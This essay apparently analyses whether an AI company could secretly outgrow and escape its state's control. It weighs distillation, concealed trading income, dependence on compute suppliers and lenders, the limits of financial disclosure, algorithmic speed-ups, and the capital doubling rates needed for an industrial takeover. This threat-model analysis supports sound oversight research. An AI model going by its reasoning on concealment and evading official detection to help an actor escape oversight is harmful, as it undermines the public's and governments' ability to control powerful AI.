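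Everyone agrees that distillation helps, but they dispute how much of the followers' progress it explains. In a June letter to US lawmakers, quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic said distillation turned American investment into a "massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors". In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese firms' AI development. The agencies said it made development much faster and cheaper, but the summary of their findings doesn't quantify either saving. Some details are also odd. For example, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

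Researchers who write about training methods tend to think distillation matters less. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* explains that distillation is most useful early on, for getting a model to reason or introducing it to a new subject. Developers then put the model through long and expensive training by trial and reward, which contributes a growing share of the final performance. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but denies that it is the main reason for Chinese progress.

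The two camps disagree about Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Both could be right, since Moonshot may have collected the data and gained little from it.

Epoch AI's view falls between the two camps. It thinks distillation could let a follower come close to a leader's general abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Many Chinese firms face a gap of roughly ten times. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy and holds its view weakly.

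Test scores show that followers have stayed close. The American think tank SCSP uses an index that combines more than 50 tests. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. SCSP warns that these scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

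A follower can also use the leader's model to do research. Suppose a leader uses its sixth model to help build a seventh, and the seventh to help build an eighth, which it sells. A follower could buy access to the eighth and use it to build a ninth, without having paid for the research behind the seventh and eighth. An intelligence explosion would then help both, and the follower might even end up ahead.

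There is some evidence of this too. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to help develop its training environments and internal systems for building models, and to research new model designs. But the leader has the eighth model first and can start on the ninth before it sells anything. It can also run more copies if it has more compute, and it can sell a version that won't help with AI development, as Anthropic already tries to do with Fable 5. A follower would need to get round those limits, or have a great deal of compute, to overtake the leader rather than stay close.

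Keeping a model off the market seems to protect it from distillation. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had made available only to selected customers. Selling products instead of models may offer less protection, because a rival can still save any model output that a product passes to the user. According to the US agencies, MiniMax collected training data from Claude Code, a product.

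However, withholding its best model might not slow a leader's rivals for long. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that losing access to the best American models would be a temporary setback for some Chinese firms, mainly the independent ones, because not all of them rely on distillation. If that is right, a leader gives up less of its advantage by selling its best model than the third premise suggests, and gains less by hiding it. A leader with far more compute could sell the model and still stay ahead for a time, but it would lose its secrecy, and officials who tested the model might start to worry.

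### How much could hidden earnings pay for?

Some trading firms have combined secrecy with very large profits for decades, so they give an idea of what a firm could earn from a model it never sold. The most famous case is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician and former code breaker Jim Simons founded in 1982. Simons refused to explain in any detail how the fund made its money. It returned almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 to 2023, according to Fortune (2024). Before fees the average was 66%, and the fund had made $100 billion in trading profits by 2019, according to The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry*.

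Medallion is also small. Monchau reports that Renaissance caps it at $15 billion and pays out anything above that each year, while Financial Advisor's *Renaissance Technologies to Shut Small Hedge Fund* describes it as a $10 billion fund open only to insiders. Large trades move prices against the trader, so a method that works with $10 billion may fail with $100 billion. At 66% a year with everything reinvested, $10 billion would become about $1.6 trillion in ten years, more than the $1 trillion of capital that Davidson's firm starts with. If the fund were held at $10 billion, the same return would produce a constant $6.6 billion a year.

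Jane Street, which trades on its own account and profits by standing ready to buy and sell, operates on a much larger scale. With only 3,500 employees, it took in $39.6 billion of trading revenue in 2025, a Wall Street record, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026). Staff received $9.38 billion of that, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street's Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). Citadel Securities, a close competitor, made about $12.2 billion in trading revenue, as Sen (2026) reported for Reuters. Non-bank trading firms together made $114 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026).

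The table shows how long each sum would pay for Anthropic's SpaceX capacity at $3.1 billion a month. The Medallion sums are the fund's average return before fees multiplied by each of its two reported sizes, so they are illustrations, not actual profits for any year.

| Source of money | Amount in a year | Months of SpaceX capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Medallion at $10 billion | $6.6 billion | 2 |
| Medallion at $15 billion | $9.9 billion | 3 |
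| Citadel Securities, 2025 revenue | $12.2 billion | 4 |
| Jane Street, 2025 revenue after pay | $30.2 billion | 10 |
| Jane Street, 2025 revenue | $39.6 billion | 13 |
| All non-bank trading firms, 2025 revenue | $114 billion | 37 |

After paying its staff, Jane Street, the most successful trading firm in the world, had $30.2 billion left, which would not have covered a full year of one AI firm's contract with one supplier. Jane Street had less than that available to spend, because it had other costs. Some of its profit also came from the rising value of its stakes in private companies, which it would have had to sell before it could spend the gains.

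Jane Street has done better in 2026. It made more than $40 billion in the first seven months, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss* (2026). At that rate it would make nearly $70 billion in the year, enough to pay SpaceX with a lot left over. But it lost $15 billion in July alone, which would have covered almost five months of the SpaceX bill. A firm that relied on trading income would need large reserves to keep paying its suppliers through a month like that.

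A firm with a far better model might trade better than anyone has before, but it would still be competing for a limited pool of money. To pay SpaceX alone, it would have to earn about a third of what all non-bank trading firms together made in 2025. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* puts the whole industry's trading revenue higher, at about $200 billion, but the firm would still need nearly a fifth of that. Traders who kept losing to it would notice, and many would stop dealing with it.

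A firm surpassing its state might also need more secrecy than Medallion and Jane Street had. Renaissance hid its methods, but people across finance knew about its returns. Jane Street's results are confidential, but newspapers reported its July loss in August. If officials heard that an AI firm had suddenly made $37 billion from trading, they would suspect that it had an unusually good model, even without knowing how the model worked.

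Hidden earnings on this scale could support a smaller project or let a firm live on its savings for some months longer. They look far too small to keep a firm at the frontier for years unless it also sold something. Anthropic already brings in $65 billion a year by selling openly, well above everything Jane Street took in during 2025. A firm that wanted both money and secrecy would therefore probably sell a weaker model and keep a better one private, which would require a long lead.

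### Making firms sell what they use

Cotra's proposal would remove that option by letting anyone buy any model that a firm used internally. The rule would not limit the firm's earnings, but the firm could no longer keep its best AI to itself, and the government and other companies could use the same model to defend themselves. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra pairs this with a second rule, that firms must train their models to obey the law and not the company. Without it, the best model a government could buy might still secretly serve the firm.

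Forcing firms to sell every model to everyone would help their followers, since Anthropic has so far seen distillation campaigns only against models that it sells to everyone. It would also make dangerous abilities easier to buy, such as Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software. A strict version of the rule would have forced Anthropic either to sell that model to everyone or not to use it at all. An exception for dangerous models would avoid that, but the most powerful models are often the easiest for firms to describe as dangerous.

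Cotra also considers keeping several firms at the same level to prevent one from dominating, but warns that a tighter race would leave them less time to make their AI safe. Her sale rule could have some of the same effect, since it would help the firms that are behind catch up.

The rule would also have to be detailed to work. A firm could obey the wording by charging a price that nobody would pay, or by selling so little capacity that customers could do nothing important with it. It could sell a version that refuses to help with AI research and use an unrestricted one itself. Firms develop new versions all the time, so the rule would have to specify which ones count as separate models and how soon the firm must offer them. Even a deadline of a few months could leave the firm far ahead of its customers if AI research had become very fast.

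Someone outside the firm would have to check all this, as Cotra acknowledges. The inspectors would need to know which models the firm was running, what it was using them for and whether it was selling the same versions. California and New York do not ask for that much in the confidential summaries they require from firms.

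## Fast growth against dependence on outside compute and capital

Even a firm that sells its best models openly may not earn enough to stay ahead. Its rivals keep adding chips, so it has to add them faster, and it must order them years before it knows how many customers it will have. It therefore relies on outside capital and rents chips from other companies. Those companies learn about its plans, attach conditions to their support and may be able to cut it off. On this argument, a firm becomes more dependent on others as it outgrows its rivals faster.

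A state can also put pressure on an AI firm through its suppliers. A firm has surpassed its state only if it could ignore an order and still have its chips a month later. If those chips are in Amazon's data centres, officials can order Amazon to switch them off, and the firm will lose the use of them unless Amazon refuses too.

Anthropic is the best-documented example. On 26 October 2026 it announced that it had filed a prospectus, the document a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). It amended the prospectus three times in November. Its shares began trading on 19 November after an offering of about $81 billion, the largest on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

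### Anthropic's income and its compute bill

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A year earlier it had spent about two dollars on compute for every dollar it earned. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the third-quarter figures.

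| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.01 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

Growing quickly is expensive. Demand for Anthropic's coding tool and office assistant surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. It told investors that short-term compute costs significantly more than compute it books for several years. Largely for that reason, an operating profit of $974 million in the second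 quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third, although $2 billion of the costs came from matching employees' donations.

Press reports disagree about how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, puts research compute at $9.7 billion for the first half of the year, which can't be right because it exceeds Anthropic's entire compute bill for those six months. The figure may be Anthropic's whole research budget, including salaries. Kahn also puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, about 27% of the compute bill, which would leave at most about $6.5 billion for research. That split fits Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, who reports that most of the money went to research and less than a third to customers.

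Anthropic's past spending suggests it hardly needs investors, but its bills are growing very quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and is now spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. Another year of fourfold growth would take that to about $160 billion, more than twice what it currently earns.

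Anthropic has to order computing capacity before it knows whether it can pay for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile, a rate it expects to exceed nine times out of ten.

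Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, the company had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June.

### What the commitments add up to

Press totals for what Anthropic has promised to spend range from about $276 billion to about $901 billion, mostly because they include different things.

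| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Sean | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as of November |
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | The October minimums for the same three, plus the most that Anthropic could spend with SpaceX |
| $475 billion | Kahn | The same, plus smaller cloud companies such as Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of purchases, plus an estimate for Google-designed chips to be delivered in 2028–2031 |
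| $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchases and leases signed by 2 November, without the estimate for 2028–2031 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same measure on 10 November |

Kahn wrongly describes the $389.9 billion as a minimum, since $120.5 billion of it is the maximum value of the SpaceX contracts, which Anthropic can leave early. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, wrongly says that Anthropic signed for all $417 billion of its purchases on 31 December 2025. Anthropic signed the large Google, Amazon and SpaceX contracts in 2026.

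The $750 billion figure first circulated before Anthropic published its prospectus. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill*, worked from a leaked draft and included up to $150 billion that Anthropic was still negotiating. The amount under negotiation is probably for the purchase that the published prospectus estimates at $125–150 billion for 2028–2031.

The November total is the most complete, but Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of it belongs to contracts that someone can already end, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or getting permits. Only $4.3 billion of this falls due in the first year. The SpaceX contracts would cost more than $4.3 billion in two months, so most of their cost cannot be in the $213.8 billion, and the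 share of the total that Anthropic could avoid paying may be larger. But the total also leaves out $150–175 billion of estimated payments that have no fixed price, which would bring Anthropic's plans to more than $1 trillion.

The firmest number is the $276.2 billion in take-or-pay commitments, which oblige the buyer to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity.

Whether Anthropic could manage without outside money depends more on when payments fall due than on their total. About $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, three times its third-quarter annual rate of $68 billion. That level is not far-fetched, since revenue rose 47% in a single quarter, but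 Anthropic could not reach it if it hid its models.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share offering added nearly $80 billion, assuming the company sold the planned proportion of the shares. If it stopped selling its AI to keep it for itself, that money would cover its compute commitments until late 2028, provided it paid nobody else. Salaries and other costs would make the money run out sooner, and any contracts it managed to cancel would make it last longer. The estimate also assumes that suppliers would keep delivering as usual to a customer that had just given up its income.

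### What suppliers and lenders get in return

Anthropic's three largest suppliers of cloud compute also own shares in it, buy its models and make their own AI. The table lists the main terms, taken from Sean and Zinner. The last column, taken from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compares what Anthropic has agreed to pay each supplier in a year with the supplier's total revenue.

| Supplier | Promised payments | How Anthropic can leave | Payments as a share of supplier's revenue |
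|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion to 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion to 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver | 2.1% |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | 63% |

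The SpaceX contracts come closest to giving a supplier a veto. Their initial periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel without cause on 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so a rival could then take back a large part of Anthropic's compute within three months. That would be expensive for SpaceX, because the contracts are worth 63% of its revenue. Google, Amazon and Microsoft need Anthropic's payments much less, but their contracts are longer.

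Suppliers also have other kinds of leverage. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers might put their own computing needs first, and that they "gain insight" into its business that could inform their own strategies. Even without reading anything on a customer's machines, a supplier knows how many chips the customer has ordered and when it wants them. If Anthropic suddenly needed far more chips for research than its sales would account for, its suppliers would be among the first outsiders to know.

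Some of the suppliers' money also comes with conditions. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but can delay it if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A firm that kept its best model secret instead of selling it would lose revenue, which could lead Google to delay its financing.

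Broadcom designs chips with Google, leases them to Anthropic, and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the debt carries 9% interest a year, or 13% for debt that Anthropic issues while in breach of the agreement. Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to what it owes instead of paying it. At 9%, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

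Outside lenders have paid for much of the equipment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and data centres. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The main part of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because those investors are also repaid last.

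Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop AI firms from growing in the near term. Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year when it announced this building programme, and lenders still financed it. This weakens the claim that fast growth must soon exhaust the supply of outside capital. But the loans are secured by the equipment. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange for the chips to be sold. At one of the data centres, Google could take over the lease if Fluidstack, which rents the site for Anthropic, stopped paying. A firm in open conflict with its state might quickly lose customers and become unable to pay, and its chips would then pass to companies that still obeyed the law.

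Anthropic has taken investment from its suppliers without letting them choose its leaders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its seven founders 50.1% of shareholder votes through a company they own together, while a separate trust elects most of the board. Anthropic's business partners mainly hold shares without votes. Agreements also limit Amazon to 12% of Anthropic and Google to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit.

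The shares may make the suppliers Anthropic's allies. Amazon values its stake at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it. A government order that crippled Anthropic would destroy much of that value, so Amazon would have a strong reason to lobby against the order. It would have much less reason to defy the order, because a fight with the US government would put far more than its stake in Anthropic at risk.

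Anthropic is trying to rely less on its competitors. Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and data centres from companies that arrange the land, power and buildings. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years before interest, according to Forlini. This gives Anthropic more control over how it uses the machines, but it still rents them. It also replaces a few large suppliers with a greater number of small ones, some of which have to borrow before they can deliver.

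### What Anthropic had to tell investors

The prospectus reveals more than anything California or New York requires Anthropic to publish about its internal models. Investors, rivals and officials can read how much Anthropic earns, spends on compute and must pay in the coming year. After the listing, it must publish accounts every quarter.

Rijo reports that Anthropic's 2 November amendment added a warning directly relevant to a software intelligence explosion. It said that the company "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. In April, Anthropic had concluded that AI was not yet speeding up its research enough to double the pace of progress. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, since Anthropic told investors it would lose to its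 rivals without self-improvement. A firm that planned to surpass its state in secret would probably not want to publish either the warning or the statement to investors.

The disclosures have large gaps, however. Anthropic published 33 supporting documents with its October filing, including contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom. It blacked out the prices of its chips, the revenue targets behind Google's financing and the capacity targets behind Amazon's. US rules allow this for confidential information that a company judges immaterial to investors. Anthropic also didn't have to publish test results for unreleased models. The accounts show how much a firm spends on research, but not how capable the resulting model is.

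The accounts also arrive late. Anthropic published its third-quarter results 33 days after the quarter ended, so if a software intelligence explosion lasted only four months, officials might see just one set of accounts before it was over. If Anthropic suddenly moved chips from customers to research, its compute costs would rise faster than its revenue. But this also happened in the third quarter, simply because Anthropic had rented chips at short notice. Officials would need to ask the company what had caused the rise.

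Staying private would hide more of a firm's dependence, but its partners' filings could still reveal some of it. SpaceX disclosed its first contract with Anthropic in its prospectus in May, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it, a deal that Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention by name. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in four of them, only one side named the other in 12, and neither did in two. Smaller suppliers were more likely to name Anthropic because the deals mattered more to their investors.

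OpenAI, a private firm, has signed compute contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from OpenAI's suppliers, and most of the contracts' value has no published cancellation terms. Outsiders can therefore estimate the size of OpenAI's plans but not how much of the spending it could cancel. A private firm could hide its rate of growth better by buying from many small private companies, but they would be unlikely to have enough chips.

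### Software progress as a way out

The best objection to the whole argument is that a firm may not need many more chips. If its algorithms improved fast enough, it could stay ahead with the compute it already has.

Recent progress gives this reply some support. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models appear to fall below the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with about a sixth of the compute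 a year later.

As a rough calculation, suppose a firm adds no chips while its rivals increase their compute fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic has increased its spending, and improve their algorithms sixfold a year. To match their combined 24-fold gain, the firm would need to improve its own algorithms 24-fold a year. Because these gains multiply, that means algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast as its rivals'. If AI doubled the speed of the firm's algorithmic research but not of its rivals', the firm would pull ahead without adding any chips.

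This calculation overstates the firm's prospects for two reasons. Rivals would copy some of its methods, and the sixfold gains came during years when researchers had more and more compute for their experiments. If a firm froze its compute, its algorithms might improve more slowly. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending is consistent with that.

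The dispute is about how well additional researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. AI could give a firm the equivalent of a million more researchers, but they would share the same machines for their experiments. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. In a standard formula, the pace of research R depends on compute C and research labour L:

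R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 today. The halves give compute and labour equal weight, which is an assumption. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can keep speeding up progress even when compute stays the same. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute eventually limits the pace of progress, however many researchers there are. The table gives the pace of progress for different values of σ when C stays at 1.

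| σ | 100 times as much research labour | Unlimited research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 0.8 | 5 times as fast | 16 times as fast |
| 2 | 30 times as fast | No limit |

Small differences in σ therefore lead to very different conclusions. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It compares how the firms changed their mix of research compute and staff as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. In the simplest model, σ was about 2.6, so labour could replace compute quite easily.

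Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the best models. As the best models grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so a firm with ten times as many chips may be able to run no more of them than before. In this version σ came out at around zero, which means that extra researchers would hardly help without extra chips. The data cover only four firms over ten years, which is very little, and they support opposite conclusions depending on whether small experiments can teach researchers what they need to know.

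Davidson argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute would probably not stop a software intelligence explosion in its early stages, though it might slow the later ones. This is mostly because researchers could adapt by running smaller experiments, planning them more carefully and abandoning failures sooner. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. Estimates from the rest of the economy, where labour and machines are often poor substitutes for each other, might therefore be too pessimistic for AI research. One objection is that some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, and researchers can only discover this by running the large ones.

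The reply needs only a limited speed-up to work for a firm that wants to surpass its state. In the rough calculation, the firm must make progress 1.8 times as fast to keep up with rivals. Even at σ = 0.8, a hundred times as much research labour would make progress five times as fast. At σ = 0.5, the firm would only just keep up. If σ is near zero, the firm has to keep buying chips, and the original argument applies fully.

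But better software can only remove the firm's need for more compute. Anthropic would still rent the chips it already uses, and its suppliers could still switch them off. A more efficient algorithm might let the firm move its most important work to a smaller set of machines that it owned. It would then no longer depend on its suppliers for that work, provided it had bought the machines, and a building with power, before its dispute with the state began. But it would have a smaller AI workforce than if it had kept the rented chips.

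### Firms that own more of what they need

Alphabet, Google's parent company, avoids many of Anthropic's problems. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs) and has its own data centres. Cape Fear Advisors' percentages imply that Alphabet's revenue is about $400 billion a year, most of it from advertising and other businesses that don't depend on having the best AI model. Alphabet could keep a model to itself for years and still pay for the chips. It also learns about a leading rival's needs by supplying it, and earns more as that rival grows.

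If any firm could meet the money and compute conditions together, it would be one like Alphabet. But Alphabet has promised Anthropic a large amount of computing capacity until 2033, and chips that Anthropic is using cannot train Google's own models. Alphabet could try to break the contract, but it would give up at least $121.3 billion of revenue and lower the value of its own stake in Anthropic. A company with many large businesses also gives its government more to fine, regulate or seize.

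A large income also doesn't guarantee that a firm can pay for everything itself. In October 2026 Meta, which like Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, was seeking up to $95 billion from a share offering to finance its AI, according to Radar Digital. If the cost of staying at the frontier keeps growing faster than advertising revenue, Alphabet may eventually need outside investors too.

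SpaceX develops its own models through xAI and owns very large data centres, but it has chosen to rent much of their capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. Parekh reports that the AI business drove SpaceX's first profit as a listed company. Owning the chips has not made SpaceX independent, because much of its income now comes from Anthropic.

Once the initial periods end, SpaceX could take the chips back on 90 days' notice and use them to build a lead of its own. It would then have to replace income equal to 63% of its revenue while paying to run the data centres. Like Anthropic, SpaceX has to divide its compute between what it sells and what it uses for its own research. Its other businesses would help pay for the change, but it also relies on the US government for launch licences and much of its rocket business.

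Google designs its TPUs and SpaceX buys its AI chips from Nvidia, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both. Anthropic has built software that lets it move work between chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. This protects it against a dispute with any one of them, but not against a problem at TSMC, which makes the chips for all four. The most advanced factories also depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and on memory chips that come mainly from three firms.

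A frontier AI firm could not replace this supply chain quickly. A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and TSMC has spent decades learning how to run one well. A firm with far better AI might learn faster, but it would still have to build the factories and buy or invent the machines, which would be hard to do in secret. The United States has used its influence over these companies and their governments to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and it could use the same influence against a firm at home.

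A firm that lost access to new chips could keep using the ones it had for several years, so if it expected to surpass its state within months, it could do without new supply from TSMC. A firm that also had to multiply its robots and factories would probably need new chips before it finished, both for the robots and for the AI that directed them. It would also need electricity in the meantime, and most large data centres get at least some of their power from a public grid, which the state can order to disconnect them.

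## Automated labour against concealment

Suppose a firm has the lead, the chips and the money. Its AI workers can design a drone, plan a mine or draft a contract, all inside data centres. But a state's economic and military power consists largely of physical things, so to match it the firm would also need factories, machines, power stations and raw materials. These take up land, need official permits and are big enough for satellites to photograph. Turning its lead into power would therefore expose the firm, probably while the state could still stop it.

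How serious this problem is depends first on speed, because officials could do little about an industrial base that appeared within weeks.

### How many doublings the firm needs

The *capital doubling time* is how long a stock of factories, machines and robots takes to build as much again. In the company appendix to his Forethought essay, Davidson "generously" assumes that the firm has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital and still has nine months before it loses its monopoly on frontier AI. Everyone else owns about $400 trillion. The firm's stock must double about 8.6 times (log₂ 400) to match that. Davidson rounds this up to nine, which requires one doubling a month. At one doubling a year, the firm would need nearly nine years.

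This assumes that everyone else's stock stays the same size. If the firm's capital doubles every *a* months and everyone else's doubles every *b* months, the firm draws level after *t* months, where

t = 8.6 / (1/a − 1/b)

The bottom of the fraction is the number of doublings that the firm gains on everyone else each month.

| Firm's doubling time | Everyone else's doubling time | Time to draw level |
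|---|---|---|
| 1 month | No growth | 8.6 months |
| 1 month | 12 months | 9.4 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.9 years |
| 12 months | No growth | 8.6 years |
| 12 months | 24 months | 17 years |
| 12 months | 12 months | Never |

Growth elsewhere hardly delays a firm that doubles its capital every month, but it can double the time needed to catch up for a firm whose capital takes a year to double. If others could copy the firm's machines, they might grow as fast as the firm, which would then never catch up. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop a foreign country from getting hold of a robot and taking it apart. He expects copying to be less of a problem for a company than for a country, because a company can more easily refuse trades that help others catch up.

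When he wrote the appendix, Davidson estimated that capital would double about once a year after the arrival of AGI, so he thought the firm would probably fail. He later added a note saying that he had picked the wrong moment, and that the relevant growth rate is how fast machines can multiply just after a software intelligence explosion, when the firm would have much better AI than at the start and would have had longer to experiment with robots. The firm could also learn from each of many successive generations of machines, while the rest of the world, with far more capital, might build as many machines in a single generation.

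The doubling time might also keep falling. If it halved with every three doublings, the firm could start at about 2.4 months and still reach $400 trillion within nine months. Davidson came to think that the most plausible scenarios involved a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that started at one month and then fell. Growing from $250 billion to $400 trillion takes 10.6 doublings. At a constant one month each, they would take over four months longer than the six-month lead. If the doubling time halved with every three doublings, they would take about four months in total. Nobody has data on how quickly the doubling time would fall, and Davidson still thought the firm would probably fail.

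A firm can surpass its host state without outgrowing the world. If the United States owns a quarter of the world's capital, about the same as its share of output, this smaller target saves only two doublings, 6.6 instead of 8.6. The firm would save more time by building only what it needed to resist force. Nobody knows how much that is, but if $10 trillion of factories were enough, the firm would need 3.3 doublings, which would take a little over three months at the fast rate and more than three years at Davidson's original rate.

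Even the first $1 trillion would be hard to hide, since the firm would have to raise more than 12 times as much as Anthropic did in its share offering.

### Could machines multiply that fast?

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most careful case for a doubling time of about a year. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, starts from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each holds. He treats robots and chips as goods that the economy produces to replace human workers. He then uses a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

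With the production methods of 2017, output could double roughly every year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If the economy reinvested only half of what it made, output would double every 20 months. Robots are not the main obstacle, since a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

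Binder assumes no new technology, and better AI could speed up growth. But starting from today's economy would slow it. The first doubling would take several years, because there are few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

He also expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. A single firm spending $1 trillion on equipment would affect fewer markets, but its competitors would find that someone else had bought the machines they wanted. Binder's calculation is for a whole economy, with its own mines, steelworks and chip factories. A firm that owned only some of these would have to buy the rest of what it needed from outsiders, who would know what it was ordering.

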